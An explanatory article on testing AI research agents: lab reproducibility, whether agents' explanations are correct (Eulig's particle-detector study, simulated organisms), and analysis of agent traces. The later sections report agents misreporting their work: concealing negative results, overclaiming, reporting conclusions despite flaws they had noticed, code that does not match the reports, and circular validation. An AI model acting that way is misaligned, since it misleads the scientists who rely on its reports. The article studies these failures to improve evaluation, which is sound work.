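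Controls can catch other false discoveries too. Google has built an agent that designs molecules and tests them with a liquid-handling robot. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a round of tests involving the protein myoglobin in which the agent seemed to have found a better molecule. Added controls showed that the molecule didn't really recognise its target. The agent revised its design rules and did better in the next round.

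### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known dispute over an automated laboratory's results was about whether it had correctly identified what it made. In November 2023, the team behind A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 attempted, in 17 days of independent operation. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon pointed to "very serious problems" with the analysis, according to Chemistry World. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then proposed to Palgrave that they work on a fuller critique.

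A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, in which a powder scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software compared each pattern with the one expected for the target. The critics doubted that the automated fitting was reliable and objected that it neglected compositional disorder, in which two elements randomly share the same positions in a crystal. A disordered version of a known material can produce nearly the same pattern as a new, ordered one.

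The A-Lab team has since re-examined the patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the new analysis. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues confirm 36 of 40 reported successes and class the other four as inconclusive. They removed one further compound from the paper because they had mistakenly included it in the training data. They also explain that "new" meant new to the software that predicted the compounds, not necessarily new to science.

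The claimed success rate is now 63% (36 compounds from 57 targets), down from 71%. Most of the identifications still stand, but the claim to have discovered dozens of new materials does not.

The correction uses the original diffraction patterns, so it tests how the team interpreted them. It can't show whether another laboratory would get the same compounds by following A-Lab's recipes. To find out, a laboratory would have to make the compounds again, preferably using a second method to identify them so that it doesn't repeat an error in the original identification.

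*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People still have to verify and interpret the results. If four in every 40 identifications remained uncertain, 1,000 apparent successes would leave about 100 for someone to check.

### Connecting an agent to different equipment

To compare an agent's results in two laboratories, the agent must be able to operate the equipment in both. This is hard, according to *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), because instruments from different makers accept different commands and return data in different formats. A-Lab has 28 devices of 16 types, and each needed a custom adapter. Coscientist, an early chemistry agent, had to read the manufacturer's documentation for each new instrument.

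Zhu and colleagues propose the Lab Agent Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to laboratory instruments. Connecting ten agents to 50 instruments individually requires writing 500 connections, but a common standard reduces this to 60, one for each agent and each instrument. Each instrument would publish a description of what it can do and its physical limits. An agent would reserve the instrument before using it and would need a person's approval for hazardous steps. Every measurement would come with its units, calibration and uncertainty.

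Zhu and colleagues haven't yet tested this design. A common standard would make it easier to send the same instruction to two laboratories, but their pumps might still deliver different amounts. Reporting calibration and uncertainty with every result would at least make such differences easier to find.

*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) tested whether an agent could write protocols for different laboratories. The agent receives a description of a laboratory's devices and the tasks they can do, and turns a scientist's request into a sequence of steps. Software checks the sequence for errors, such as a setting outside the allowed range, and the agent corrects them.

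The paper's summary mentions three simulated laboratories and reports a 97% success rate on the first attempt, but that rate comes from only one of them, a virtual laboratory for mixing colours. There, the agent wrote a correct protocol in 63 of 65 attempts at four requests. One failed protocol mixed colours without first fetching a beaker. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 89% to almost 100%, but it applies only to those four requests.

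Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the other two laboratories separately. The agent succeeded in all ten attempts at writing a protocol to weigh a vial, even though the list of equipment included devices it didn't need. It also wrote two short protocols correctly for a platform that purifies drugs by crystallising them. Its first attempt at the full 15-step process had two faults. It aimed only for a high yield, while the original also aims for purity and the removal of impurities, and it varied the shaking speed, which the original holds constant.

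In the SLAC study, shaking and stirring were among the main reasons that laboratories disagreed. The software check can't catch a mistake like this, because varying the speed is a valid instruction. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that most errors came from the agent making assumptions instead of asking. In the weighing task, for instance, it assumed that the balance didn't need zeroing. When they gave it a tool for asking the scientist questions, it asked about the goals missing from the crystallisation request.

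These tests show that an agent can adapt its instructions to a new list of equipment. None of them involved real chemicals, so they can't show whether the experiments would give the same results.

### Has anyone tested one agent in several laboratories?

The largest experiment across several sites was a search for organic materials for possible use in lasers. Zhu and colleagues describe how Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues ran a single AI-managed campaign across laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka. They made and measured more than 1,000 candidates and identified 21 top performers. Software proposed experiments and collected the results from all five sites, which didn't have to work at the same time.

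This shows that one system can coordinate distant laboratories, although connecting the five took custom engineering that wouldn't carry over to a sixth. The aim was for the laboratories to find good materials together, not for each to repeat the whole search and compare answers. Such a campaign can succeed even if its laboratories would get different answers when each ran the whole search.

Several other projects come close to a direct test:

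- ChemAgents, a team of cooperating AI agents, carried out six chemistry tasks in one laboratory and a seventh in another. Because the seventh task was a different one, Xu and colleagues don't accept it as evidence of transfer between laboratories.
- *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an agent that ran experiments on two physical platforms. These were case studies of whether the agent could turn a stated goal into a valid set of experiments, not a comparison of one result on both platforms. In separate benchmarks, how well the agent optimised and how reliably it operated were distinct properties, so a good result on one platform doesn't guarantee smooth operation on the next.
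- Aspuru-Guzik (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, reports a system that designs and sets up its own laboratory, and that worked with several kinds of robot. Its full real-world test was one experiment, which made tiny light-emitting crystals called quantum dots. On the project's website, Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *Self-Building Labs*, list sharing skills between laboratories as something for the future.

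None of these studies had the same agent answer the same question independently in two or more physical laboratories and checked whether the answers agreed within a margin set in advance. Xu and colleagues list such a test among the field's open problems.

Standard equipment could make experiments easier to repeat in another laboratory. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a system, built from a commercial laboratory robot and light-absorption reader, that mixes red, yellow and blue dyes with water to match a target spectrum. A language-model agent matched all three targets in fewer rounds than Bayesian optimisation did, the reverse of the result in SlowLab's simulated greenhouses. The experiment used one platform, but other laboratories could buy the same instruments and repeat it. Getting the same result would be fairly easy, since the apparatus would barely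 change and dyes are simpler than most chemistry.

A fuller test would use laboratories with different equipment. Xu and colleagues would also count the work of adapting the agent, including recalibration and experts' time. If engineers spend three weeks adjusting an agent before its results match the original ones, the match is partly due to their work.

The tester should also run a fixed recipe in every laboratory. Suppose the agent reaches a yield of 80% in one laboratory and 70% in another. If the fixed recipe's yield also falls by 10 points, from 75% to 65%, the second laboratory probably gets lower yields whoever chooses the settings. If the fixed recipe's yield stays at 75%, the agent's yield has gone from 5 points above it to 5 points below, and the tester should look for the cause in how the agent chose its experiments.

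## Testing whether the stated explanation is correct

A result can hold in every laboratory that tests it and still have the wrong explanation. For example, the agent with the patient records attributed an age difference to slower kidneys, although its own tables linked the difference to higher doses. Mechanism fidelity is whether an agent's explanation is correct under all the conditions where the agent claims it applies.

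### Fixing a fault without finding it

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated organisms to measure how often agents succeed without understanding why. Each organism has 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three outside signals and three visible traits. A hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range. The agent can run 31 experiments, in which it raises, lowers or blocks a gene or switches on a signal. It must name the fault before it tries a repair, so it can't work out the diagnosis from a repair that happened to succeed.

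Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus diagnosed only 55% of them and Sonnet 35%. A repair can work without a diagnosis because genes act in chains. If gene A is stuck on and drives gene B, which drives the trait, blocking B restores the trait even if the agent never suspected A.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee a correct explanation either. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to predict the frequency of a simulated crystal and to state which of its properties affect which. On systems with six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time when it had only past measurements, but its map of causes scored 0.47 out of 1. When it could also run experiments, its map improved to 0.80 but its prediction accuracy fell to 80%, so scoring only the predictions would have favored the condition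 with the worse explanation.

### When more data can't decide

Repeating an experiment can't separate two explanations that predict the same results for it. More generally, Xu and colleagues state that two explanations are indistinguishable, or observationally equivalent, when, whatever has happened so far, they give the same probabilities for the results of every experiment the agent could still run.

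McCormick (2026), in *Position*, gives an example from Mendel's peas. Mendel crossed plants that had round yellow peas with plants that had wrinkled green ones, and all the offspring had round yellow peas. When he crossed those offspring with each other, the next generation had about 9 round yellow peas for every 3 round green, 3 wrinkled yellow and 1 wrinkled green. Mendel's explanation is that each plant carries two copies of a factor for shape and two for colour, and passes on one of each at random. The factors for round and yellow mask the others.

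McCormick's rival explanation replaces inheritance with two weighted coins for each pea. One makes the pea round with probability 3/4, and the other makes it yellow with probability 3/4. A round yellow pea then has probability 3/4 × 3/4, or 9/16, and the other three kinds have probabilities 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16. These are exactly Mendel's proportions, so counting more peas from the same cross would never favour either explanation.

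Crossing a hybrid plant with a wrinkled green one instead would easily distinguish the two explanations. Mendel's rule predicts equal numbers of all four kinds, while the coins still predict 9:3:3:1. Among 100 peas, about 25 would be round and yellow under Mendel's rule, compared with about 56 under the coins.

McCormick also proves that if two explanations fit the data equally well but give different answers to a question, any method that always gives a single answer will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. McCormick argues that language models make this worse because they tend to turn a set of possible explanations into one fluent story. Choosing the simplest explanation is a reasonable habit, but it adds an assumption that doesn't come from the data.

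Observational equivalence, where no available experiment can separate a rival fault from the true one, accounts for only a few of the wrong diagnoses in Gogleva and colleagues' organisms. It affected seven of the 60 organisms. In 39 others, rival faults matched the initial symptoms but some experiment could rule them out, and the remaining 14 had no rival faults. The seven language models correctly diagnosed about 30% of the organisms for which the evidence was obtainable.

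The patient records could have the same problem as the peas. If both hospitals set the dose strictly by age, slow kidneys and high doses both predict a stronger effect in older patients, and more records from those hospitals won't show which explanation is correct. Xu and colleagues list three ways to resolve this, which are a new measurement, a new intervention or an added assumption. The tester could measure how much of the drug stays in the blood for each milligram given, or find a hospital that gives everyone the same dose.

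### Wrong explanations in a particle detector

The main study of this problem is Eulig's *Position* (2026), a different paper from McCormick's. Eulig had agents work with a simulation of a light detector buried in ice. A fast charged particle gives off light as it passes, and the detector records when each photon (particle of light) arrives. The agents had to find out whether the arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons.

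A muon travels in a straight line and gives off light at a fixed angle, so only a short stretch of its path shines directly at the detector. That light arrives in a sharp burst, followed by a thin tail of stray photons. An electron quickly sets off a shower of other particles, and the light from the shower arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. A sound way to tell them apart is therefore the share of an event's photons that arrive within one nanosecond of its first photon:

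early fraction = photons within 1 ns of the first / all photons in the event

Eulig wrote four prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each prompt five times, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted each prompt once, for 28 runs in total. The table shows the number of Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism (CAWM) cases.

| Prompt | What the agent received besides the question | CAWM, Claude | CAWM, Gemini |
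|---|---|---|---|
| A | No hints | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| B | A five-step process that included challenging its own conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| C | The formula for the early fraction and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| D | Two measures to compute, and background with one partly true claim and one false claim | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

A run counts as CAWM if its result reappears when someone reruns the agent's method on the agent's own data, but its explanation contradicts those data or goes beyond what the tested conditions support. In one run, Gemini reported near-perfect separation at 10 metres when its data showed almost none, so Eulig classed the run as an ordinary failure rather than CAWM.

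The three Claude agents that went wrong under prompt A started from a good idea, that early light mattered, but they counted the photons in the first 20% to 25% of each event's own time range instead of within a fixed time window.

| Measure | Distance | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' share of early light | 10 m | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Agents' share of early light | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |
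| Share within 1 ns | 10 m | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Share within 1 ns | 17 m | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The agents' measure separates electrons from muons at 10 metres. The agents' explanation was that the electron's compact shower sends more of its light early. But the one-nanosecond measure, computed from the same events, shows that muons have more early light.

Their measure works at 10 metres because electrons produce more photons there, typically 114 per event against 14 for muons. With that many photons, at least one is likely to arrive very late. If the last one arrives at 200 nanoseconds, the first quarter of the event lasts 50 nanoseconds and includes almost all the photons. A muon event with few photons might last only 12 nanoseconds, so its first quarter lasts 3 nanoseconds. At 25 metres both particles produce about four photons per event, and the difference disappears.

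Under prompt C, all five Claude agents computed the one-nanosecond measure correctly, so they were able to do the calculation. Under prompt B, four of the five tried only windows of 5 nanoseconds or more, which blurred the difference, and then switched to counting photons or to a statistical classifier. Those runs count as free of CAWM partly because the agents gave no explanation of their final measures that could be wrong.

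The exact 95% confidence interval is 6% to 44% for four cases in 20 runs, and 9% to 76% for three in eight. Eulig claims that the problem exists but makes no claim about how common it is. Prompt B's process may have helped Claude, but the difference between three in five and none in five could easily be luck, and both Gemini runs with that prompt were CAWM. The Gemini models also used a different scaffold, so comparing them with Claude doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

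All 28 runs used one simulation, and Eulig alone classified them, after seeing the results. The classification involved judgement. The three agents under prompt A each gave the false explanation for a measure they had computed in addition to their main one, so a stricter reader might have counted fewer cases. Eulig has published the simulation data, so others can recompute the numbers behind each decision.

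### Stating where the claim should hold and fail

A tester can first ask the agent where its explanation should hold, where it should fail, and what result would prove it wrong. McCormick wants every claimed mechanism to come with a result that would disprove it. For the patient records, the agent would turn "ageing kidneys clear the drug more slowly" into the prediction that older patients will respond more strongly than younger ones on the same dose, unless their kidneys work normally.

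This exposes explanations that are too vague to predict anything, but not clear explanations that are false. The three agents under prompt A honestly reported that their measure weakened with distance, but were still wrong about why it worked.

The tester should also check that the prediction follows from the explanation, because agents are bad at this step. Gogleva and colleagues gave seven models the full record of an investigation and two possible faults. The models chose the right fault in 88% to 100% of cases when the record included what each fault predicted for every experiment, but in 51% to 74% when they had to work out the predictions themselves. If a simulator is available, the tester can use it to produce the predictions.

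### Testing a neighbouring condition

Eulig's regime-shift check tests the explanation at a setting the agent didn't use to support it. The tester writes the explanation as a directional prediction, such as "electrons will have the wider spread of arrival times at 20 metres", then looks up the result at that setting or runs one more simulation to get it. If the prediction fails, a person reviews the explanation before anyone relies on it.

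One Gemini agent argued that electron showers always spread arrival times more widely than muon tracks do. Its data supported this at 10 metres, where the spread was 5.7 nanoseconds for electrons and 4.7 for muons. But at 20 metres the spread was 9.1 nanoseconds for electrons and 10.3 for muons, and muons still had the wider spread at 25 metres. The agent already had these numbers. The regime-shift check flagged this run and three of the other six CAWM cases.

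The check works only if the wrong explanation predicts a different result in the new setting. Data from a third hospital that also gives older patients higher doses would fit the kidney explanation again. The tester should pick the setting, because agents don't seem to look for settings that distinguish rival explanations. In Gogleva and colleagues' study, 24% of the agents' experiments could distinguish the true fault from a rival, compared with 19% of experiments picked at random.

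The predicted difference also has to be larger than the noise. When two faults predicted nearly the same reading, the seven models recognised only 30% to 53% of the time that the result was uninformative. Otherwise they usually chose the fault whose prediction was slightly closer. Another Gemini agent in Eulig's study failed the check because electrons had the wider spread in its single run at 25 metres. Muons had the wider spread across all the runs at that distance, so the reversal was due to chance, although the agent's explanation was wrong for other reasons.

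### Recomputing the claim from the agent's own data

In recomputation, the tester calculates each number or comparison in the explanation from the data the agent already has, so no new experiment is needed. In the patient records, this means comparing older and younger patients who took the same dose. If the difference between the age groups disappears, the dose probably explains it.

In Eulig's study, one Claude agent under prompt D claimed that the length of a muon's path spreads its light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. The agent's own table gave a spread of 6.7 nanoseconds at 10 metres, barely more than the electron's 6.5. A script with no physics built into it could have found this contradiction.

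The three cases under prompt A were harder to catch because the agents' figures were correct for the measure they chose. Eulig caught them by calculating the one-nanosecond measure on the same events, which requires knowing the right measure in advance. A tester can know it when an agent repeats known science, but may have nothing to compare with when the discovery is new.

Agents can do some of this checking themselves. Yang and colleagues found that in failed runs, the agent tended to end with a hypothesis that contradicted its own measurements, even though it had about half of its experiments left. Adding a step that compared the hypothesis with those measurements raised the success rate from 48% to 60% on systems with four variables. The gain is only six more successes on a set of 50 systems, so it could be partly luck.

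An explanation that fits all the existing data also passes, whether or not it is true. Recomputing Mendel's ratios would confirm the weighted coins.

### Planting a false belief

A tester can also put a false statement in the instructions and see whether the agent corrects it. Prompt D included the false claim that electrons should produce more early light because their showers are compact. All five Claude agents and both Gemini agents rejected the claim after looking at their data.

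The agent that claimed a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds was one of them. It noted that muons had about twice as much early light as electrons, the opposite of what the prompt had said. It then rejected early light as a measure, saying that the direction of the difference wasn't consistent. But its own table showed more early light for muons at all three distances. It chose the overall spread of arrival times instead and defended that choice with the false account of the muon's path. A Gemini agent also rejected the planted claim, then defended a false explanation of its own.

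Eulig concludes that an agent can be honest about one claim and careless about the next. The planted claim was also easy to reject, because the prompt told the agents to calculate the exact quantity that the claim described. Miao and colleagues used disputed questions that no single number could settle, and there a planted belief did shift the conclusions. A planted belief therefore tests whether the agent will contradict the user on that point, but doesn't test the explanation the agent comes up with itself.

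### Removing the supposed cause

If an explanation is correct, removing the cause it names should remove the effect. The scientist with the patient records could repeat the analysis using only patients with healthy kidneys. If older patients still respond more strongly, slow kidneys can't be the whole explanation.

Removing a rival cause is just as useful. Several of Eulig's agents thought muon light was spread in time because of the length of the muon's path. When Eulig removed the latest 5% of photons from each event, the muon spread at 10 metres fell from 7.2 nanoseconds to 2.6, so a few late photons had produced most of it. The one-nanosecond measure hardly changed.

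The effect can also disappear when the tester removes something other than the original cause. For example, if a trait is lost because gene A is faulty and blocking gene B restores it, the test shows only that B is part of the causal chain. Conversely, the effect can persist after the tester removes a real cause if something else then produces it.

Both raising and lowering the activity of a suspected cause gives more information than changing it in only one direction. In Gogleva and colleagues' study, agents named the fault correctly in 71% of sessions in which they had done both to the faulty part, compared with 4% of sessions in which they had changed its activity in only one direction. The extra experiment may not have caused this difference, because an agent that already suspected the right gene would have had more reason to test it twice.

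An agent's report usually implies that its conclusion came from the data. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested this on 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. They ran the same agents on altered versions of the data files, in which the evidence for the answer was missing or pointed to a different answer.

The Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. Only 41% of their runs gave the right answer, changed or qualified it when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. One agent, asked which gene identifies a type of cell, noticed that PECAM1 was missing from the dataset and chose it anyway as "the only option left". The multiple-choice format encouraged this kind of elimination.

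Prior knowledge seems to be a large part of the reason. On ten questions about genes, agents followed the reversed evidence in 58% of runs when they could see the gene names and in 93% when codes replaced the names. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-established biology, but in most of the runs where agents kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict.

Zhang and Li also prove that no score based on one run with the original data can show whether the answer depended on those data. The problem is again observational equivalence, this time between agents. Two agents could take the same steps and give the same answer on the original files, even if only one of them would change its answer when the evidence changed.

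### What a passed check is worth

All of these checks are better at exposing a wrong explanation than at confirming a right one. How much a pass should raise a tester's confidence depends on how often wrong explanations pass as well:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate if right / pass rate if wrong)

Suppose a correct explanation passes a check 90% of the time, failing the other 10% because of noise, and a wrong explanation passes 30% of the time. A pass then triples the odds that the explanation is correct, while a failure divides them by seven, because wrong explanations fail 70% of the time and correct ones 10%.

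| Chance that the explanation is right, before the check | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 5% |
| 50% | 75% | 13% |
| 80% | 92% | 36% |

Three passes would raise the probability that an explanation is correct from 50% to 96%, but only if the checks are independent. Repeated runs of the same check at the same setting are not independent, because a wrong explanation that predicts the right result there will keep passing. If two explanations predict the same result for every possible check, they pass at the same rate, so a pass doesn't change the odds between them.

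Eulig's repeated simulations show how much the choice of setting matters. The correct claim, that muons have more early light, held in every run at 10 metres. Agents used the false account of the muon's path to defend the claim that muon light has the wider spread, which held in 15 of 25 runs. A pass at 10 metres would therefore multiply the odds that the explanation is correct by about 1.7, and a failure would be strong evidence against it.

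At 25 metres so few photons arrive that the correct claim held in only 15 of 26 runs, while the claim about spread held in 21. A tester who used a single run at that distance would have been more likely to pass the wrong explanation than the right one. More events per run would reduce this noise, but the wrong explanation would still pass because muons do have the wider spread at 25 metres.

A tester can estimate the pass rates by running the check on explanations already known to be right or wrong. Eulig's two checks together flagged all seven CAWM cases, but Eulig designed them after classifying the runs. Even if Eulig had designed them first, seven out of seven would be compatible with checks that miss up to 41% of wrong explanations. A tester would also need to know how often the checks flag correct explanations.

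### Whether a useful prediction needs a true explanation

Many people who use a prediction don't care why it works. For much of the 19th century, doctors believed that foul air caused epidemics. McCormick points out that foul surroundings did predict disease, and that the sanitary reforms based on this theory often improved health. Gogleva and colleagues' agents restored organisms to health without finding the fault. Eulig accepts that checking results alone is enough when the conditions of use match those of the test, as when a classifier will only see the kind of data its developers tested it on.

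Outside those conditions, the user has to know where the prediction stops working. Testing can find some of these limits even if no one can explain why the prediction works. The three agents under prompt A found that their measure weakened with distance, and their advice about distance was sound. But their measure depended on the number of photons, so it would probably also change with the particle's energy or the detector's sensitivity. A user who believed that it captured the first flash of light would have no reason to test for those changes. Similarly, someone who blamed epidemics on foul air would have had no reason to suspect water that looked and smelled clean.

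McCormick doesn't ask scientists to identify the mechanism before they publish or act. An agent can report a prediction, the conditions under which it has held and the explanations that remain possible. For the patient records, the agent could report that older patients responded more strongly at two hospitals that also gave them higher doses, and that the cause is unsettled. A doctor at a hospital that gives everyone the same dose would then know to check whether the age difference appears there before relying on it.

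## Examining how the agent reached its answer

When the agent with the patient records blamed ageing kidneys, its own tables already showed a link between age and dose. The trace would show whether the agent opened those tables and what it did next. But a trace can run to hundreds of steps, and few people will read many traces closely. Labelling each step and linking the steps that depend on each other lets a tester search many traces for the same fault.

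### Labelling and linking the steps

A hypothesis is a claim that the agent could still revise. A test is any action that seeks information, such as an experiment or a look-up, and evidence is what comes back. A judgement interprets the evidence. An update replaces one hypothesis with another, and a commitment is a conclusion that the agent has settled on. Here is a short invented trace from the patient-records example:

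| Step | What the trace contains | Label | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Older patients clear the drug slowly, so it should work better in them" | Hypothesis | – |
| 2 | The agent compares the fall in blood pressure by age group | Test | 1 |
| 3 | The fall is 3 mmHg larger in older patients | Evidence | 2 |
| 4 | "This fits slow clearance" | Judgement | 3 |
| 5 | The agent tabulates dose by age group | Test | – |
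| 6 | Older patients received higher doses | Evidence | 5 |
| 7 | "Slow clearance explains the difference" | Commitment | 4 |

The agent never used the result it collected in step 6. It also never updated its hypothesis, and it ran only one test, which the hypothesis would have passed whether the cause was slow kidneys or high doses. A better agent would have responded to step 6 with a second hypothesis, that the dose explains the difference, and then compared patients on the same dose.

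Once the labels and links exist, a short program can count these patterns. An ignored result is evidence with no onward link. Revision after refutation is evidence that leads from an old hypothesis to a new one. Convergent testing is checking one hypothesis with at least two independent tests.

### A study of 25,000 runs

In April 2026, N. M. Anoop Krishnan, Kevin Jablonka and colleagues released a study that applied this method to scientific agents. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two scaffolds, in more than 25,000 runs. One scaffold, ReAct, has the model write out its reasoning before each action. The other only passes the model's commands to the tools.

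The tasks covered eight domains. In three, the agent had to form and test hypotheses: identifying the ions in a solution by adding reagents, working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, and inferring a hidden circuit from resistance measurements. In a fourth, it had to plan how to synthesise a molecule. Tasks in the other four were closer to following a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope.

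Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled a sample of the ReAct traces (619, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*). The agent ignored evidence at least once in 68% of them, revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 26%, and used convergent tests in 7%.

In one trace, the agent requested a list of molecules with the right chemical formula and received 20 candidates, including the correct one. It then guessed structures one at a time without going back to the list. In another, the agent simulated the spectrum of its proposed molecule and found six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester" but still submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

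The team also measured repeatability with pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. Pass^k fell below 0.1 by k = 4 on the hypothesis-driven tasks.

The team tested what would help by starting new runs with steps from an earlier successful run. The scaffold replayed the commands, so the new run continued from a real intermediate state. On procedural tasks, one or two successful steps were enough to raise the success rate. On spectra, ions and synthesis planning, the agent improved only when it received all but the last step or two. With one or two early steps, pass^k on the hypothesis-driven tasks still fell below 0.05 by four to six runs. Late steps from a failed run cut the success rate on those tasks to 12% or less.

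Finally, the team estimated how much of the variation in success came from each source. The choice of base model accounted for 45% (90% interval, 41.4% to 48.8%), the domain and difficulty level for 33%, and the particular task for 21%. The scaffold and the wording of the tool descriptions together accounted for less than 2%. The study's summary gives the base model's share as 41.4%, which is the lower end of the interval.

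The team concludes that better scaffolds alone can't fix these habits and that developers will have to train models to reason scientifically. But both scaffolds were simple, and neither used separate planning, a summary of earlier results or a second agent as critic. The small share for scaffolds means these two made little difference, but how much a better one could help is still unknown.

### What the rates can and can't support

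The overall figures hide large differences between the models.

| Share of traces containing the pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A result that the agent never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A hypothesis that it never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| A revision after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| A contradiction that it left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
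| Convergent tests | 13% | 2% | 6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most successful of the three, yet it left a result unused more often than the others, possibly because it made the most tool calls. A trace counts as ignoring evidence if even one result goes unused, so longer traces are more likely to qualify. If an agent had a 95% chance of using each result, the chance of leaving at least one unused would be 23% in a trace with five results and 68% in a trace with 22. The rate therefore doesn't mean that agents ignored 68% of their evidence.

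The 26% for revision is also easy to misread, because it is a share of all traces, including those in which no evidence went against the agent's hypothesis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41% of traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%, so it may have responded properly to most conflicts between its evidence and its hypothesis.

A passage in the study's appendix states that 4% of Claude's traces and 1% of GPT-4o's contained such a revision, but the table it cites gives 41% and 21%. The table is closer to the headline figure of 26%, and the passage may be left over from an earlier version of the analysis.

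A larger worry is that links Claude missed while labelling could raise the rate of ignored evidence. Claude's instructions were to leave out any link it was unsure of. It also read each trace in overlapping stretches of 20 messages, each starting 15 messages after the last, so it never saw, for example, messages 15 and 21 together. If the agent used a result much later, Claude could miss the connection, and the program would count the result as ignored.

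Three experts checked the labels on 25 traces. They agreed with each other 92.6% of the time and with Claude 95.7% of the time. But they seem to have rated the labels and links that Claude had proposed, and nearly always rated them correct. This suggests that the proposed links were mostly sound, but it doesn't measure how many links Claude missed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was only 0.07 between the experts because almost every rating was the same. A version that allows for lopsided ratings gave 0.85.

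Agents may also have ignored some of the evidence because the scaffold had removed it. When a run grew too long for the model's context window, the scaffold cut earlier tool outputs to 100 characters.

Not every task calls for hypotheses, either. With ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got full marks on the steps of placing a molecule on a catalyst's surface, but only about half marks on working out structures from spectra. The team found similar reasoning patterns in both kinds of task and treats this as a failure to adapt. On the surface task, though, an agent that never revised a hypothesis may have had nothing to revise. The low rates are more worrying in the structure and ion tasks, where the agent has to rule out alternatives to find the answer.

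The fall in pass^k is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than it looks. For the experiment with inserted steps, the team chose tasks that agents had solved between 20% and 80% of the time. An agent that solves a task half the time has a pass^4 of 6% and a pass^5 of 3%, however well it reasons. The experiment's result also has a simple alternative explanation. The first steps of a structure problem are usually to order the standard spectra, which the agent would have done anyway, so inserting them helps little.

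The individual traces are harder to dispute than the percentages. An agent that rejects a molecule in writing and then submits it has made a mistake, regardless of how often this happens. The study supports the claim that these models often left evidence unused and contradictions unresolved, but its percentages depend too much on the labelling to measure how scientifically an agent reasons.

### Whole research projects with newer models

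The models in that study are now old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and even Claude Sonnet 4.5 is several releases behind. Science News says that agents built on reasoning models still need testing on the same tasks, although GPT-OSS-120B already produces some reasoning text. No one seems to have repeated the labelling with current models, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 68%.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar faults in newer models. It introduces AutoResearchEval, a set of 100 research tasks drawn from published papers in seven fields. Each task gives the agent the prior knowledge and the open problem, but not the paper's method or findings. The agent then carries out the whole project, from forming an idea to reviewing its own report. Eight combinations of model and scaffold, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude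 Sonnet 5, each attempted every task once, producing 800 traces that averaged 92 steps.

Experts read traces without a checklist, noted whatever went wrong and grouped the faults into 45 patterns. An AI judge then examined all 800 traces, along with the code, data and logs from each run. It had to cite specific evidence for every fault it reported, such as a log line or a number in a file. It found 12,712 faults, or about 16 per trace. Crashes and other engineering problems made up only 8% of them.

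| Failure pattern | Share of the 800 traces |
|---|---|
| The agent found a serious flaw in its work and reported the conclusion anyway | 83% |
| It claimed too much and concealed negative results | 78% |
| It drew a conclusion that its method didn't support | 78% |
| Its code didn't do what the report described | 72% |
| It validated its result in a circular way or took a similar shortcut | 69% |
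| It got the right result for the wrong reason | 44% |

One agent compared a simple model with a neural network for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained about 8% of the variation in the data, while the agent noted that more than 60% was typical. In its review, the agent wrote that the headline finding was "therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a basic comparison, but it did neither and left the 22.4% figure in the abstract.

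Traces can also reveal poor decisions that a final report would leave out. Another agent was scored on its average across six sub-problems. It scored −12.1 on one of them, far below the rest. The agent correctly identified this as the main problem, but after one failed attempt at it, spent its remaining effort on a sub-problem where it was already ahead, raising that score from 0.38 to 0.79. This raised the average by 0.07, while halving the deficit on the worst sub-problem would have raised it by 1.

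Fei and colleagues compared their judge with three experts on 50 traces. About 85% of the faults it reported matched the experts' labels, and it found about 81% of the faults they identified. Its false reports and missed faults nearly cancel in the total count, but they could badly distort the rate for a single pattern. A simpler judge that read only the transcript found 64% of the experts' faults, so access to the files mattered.

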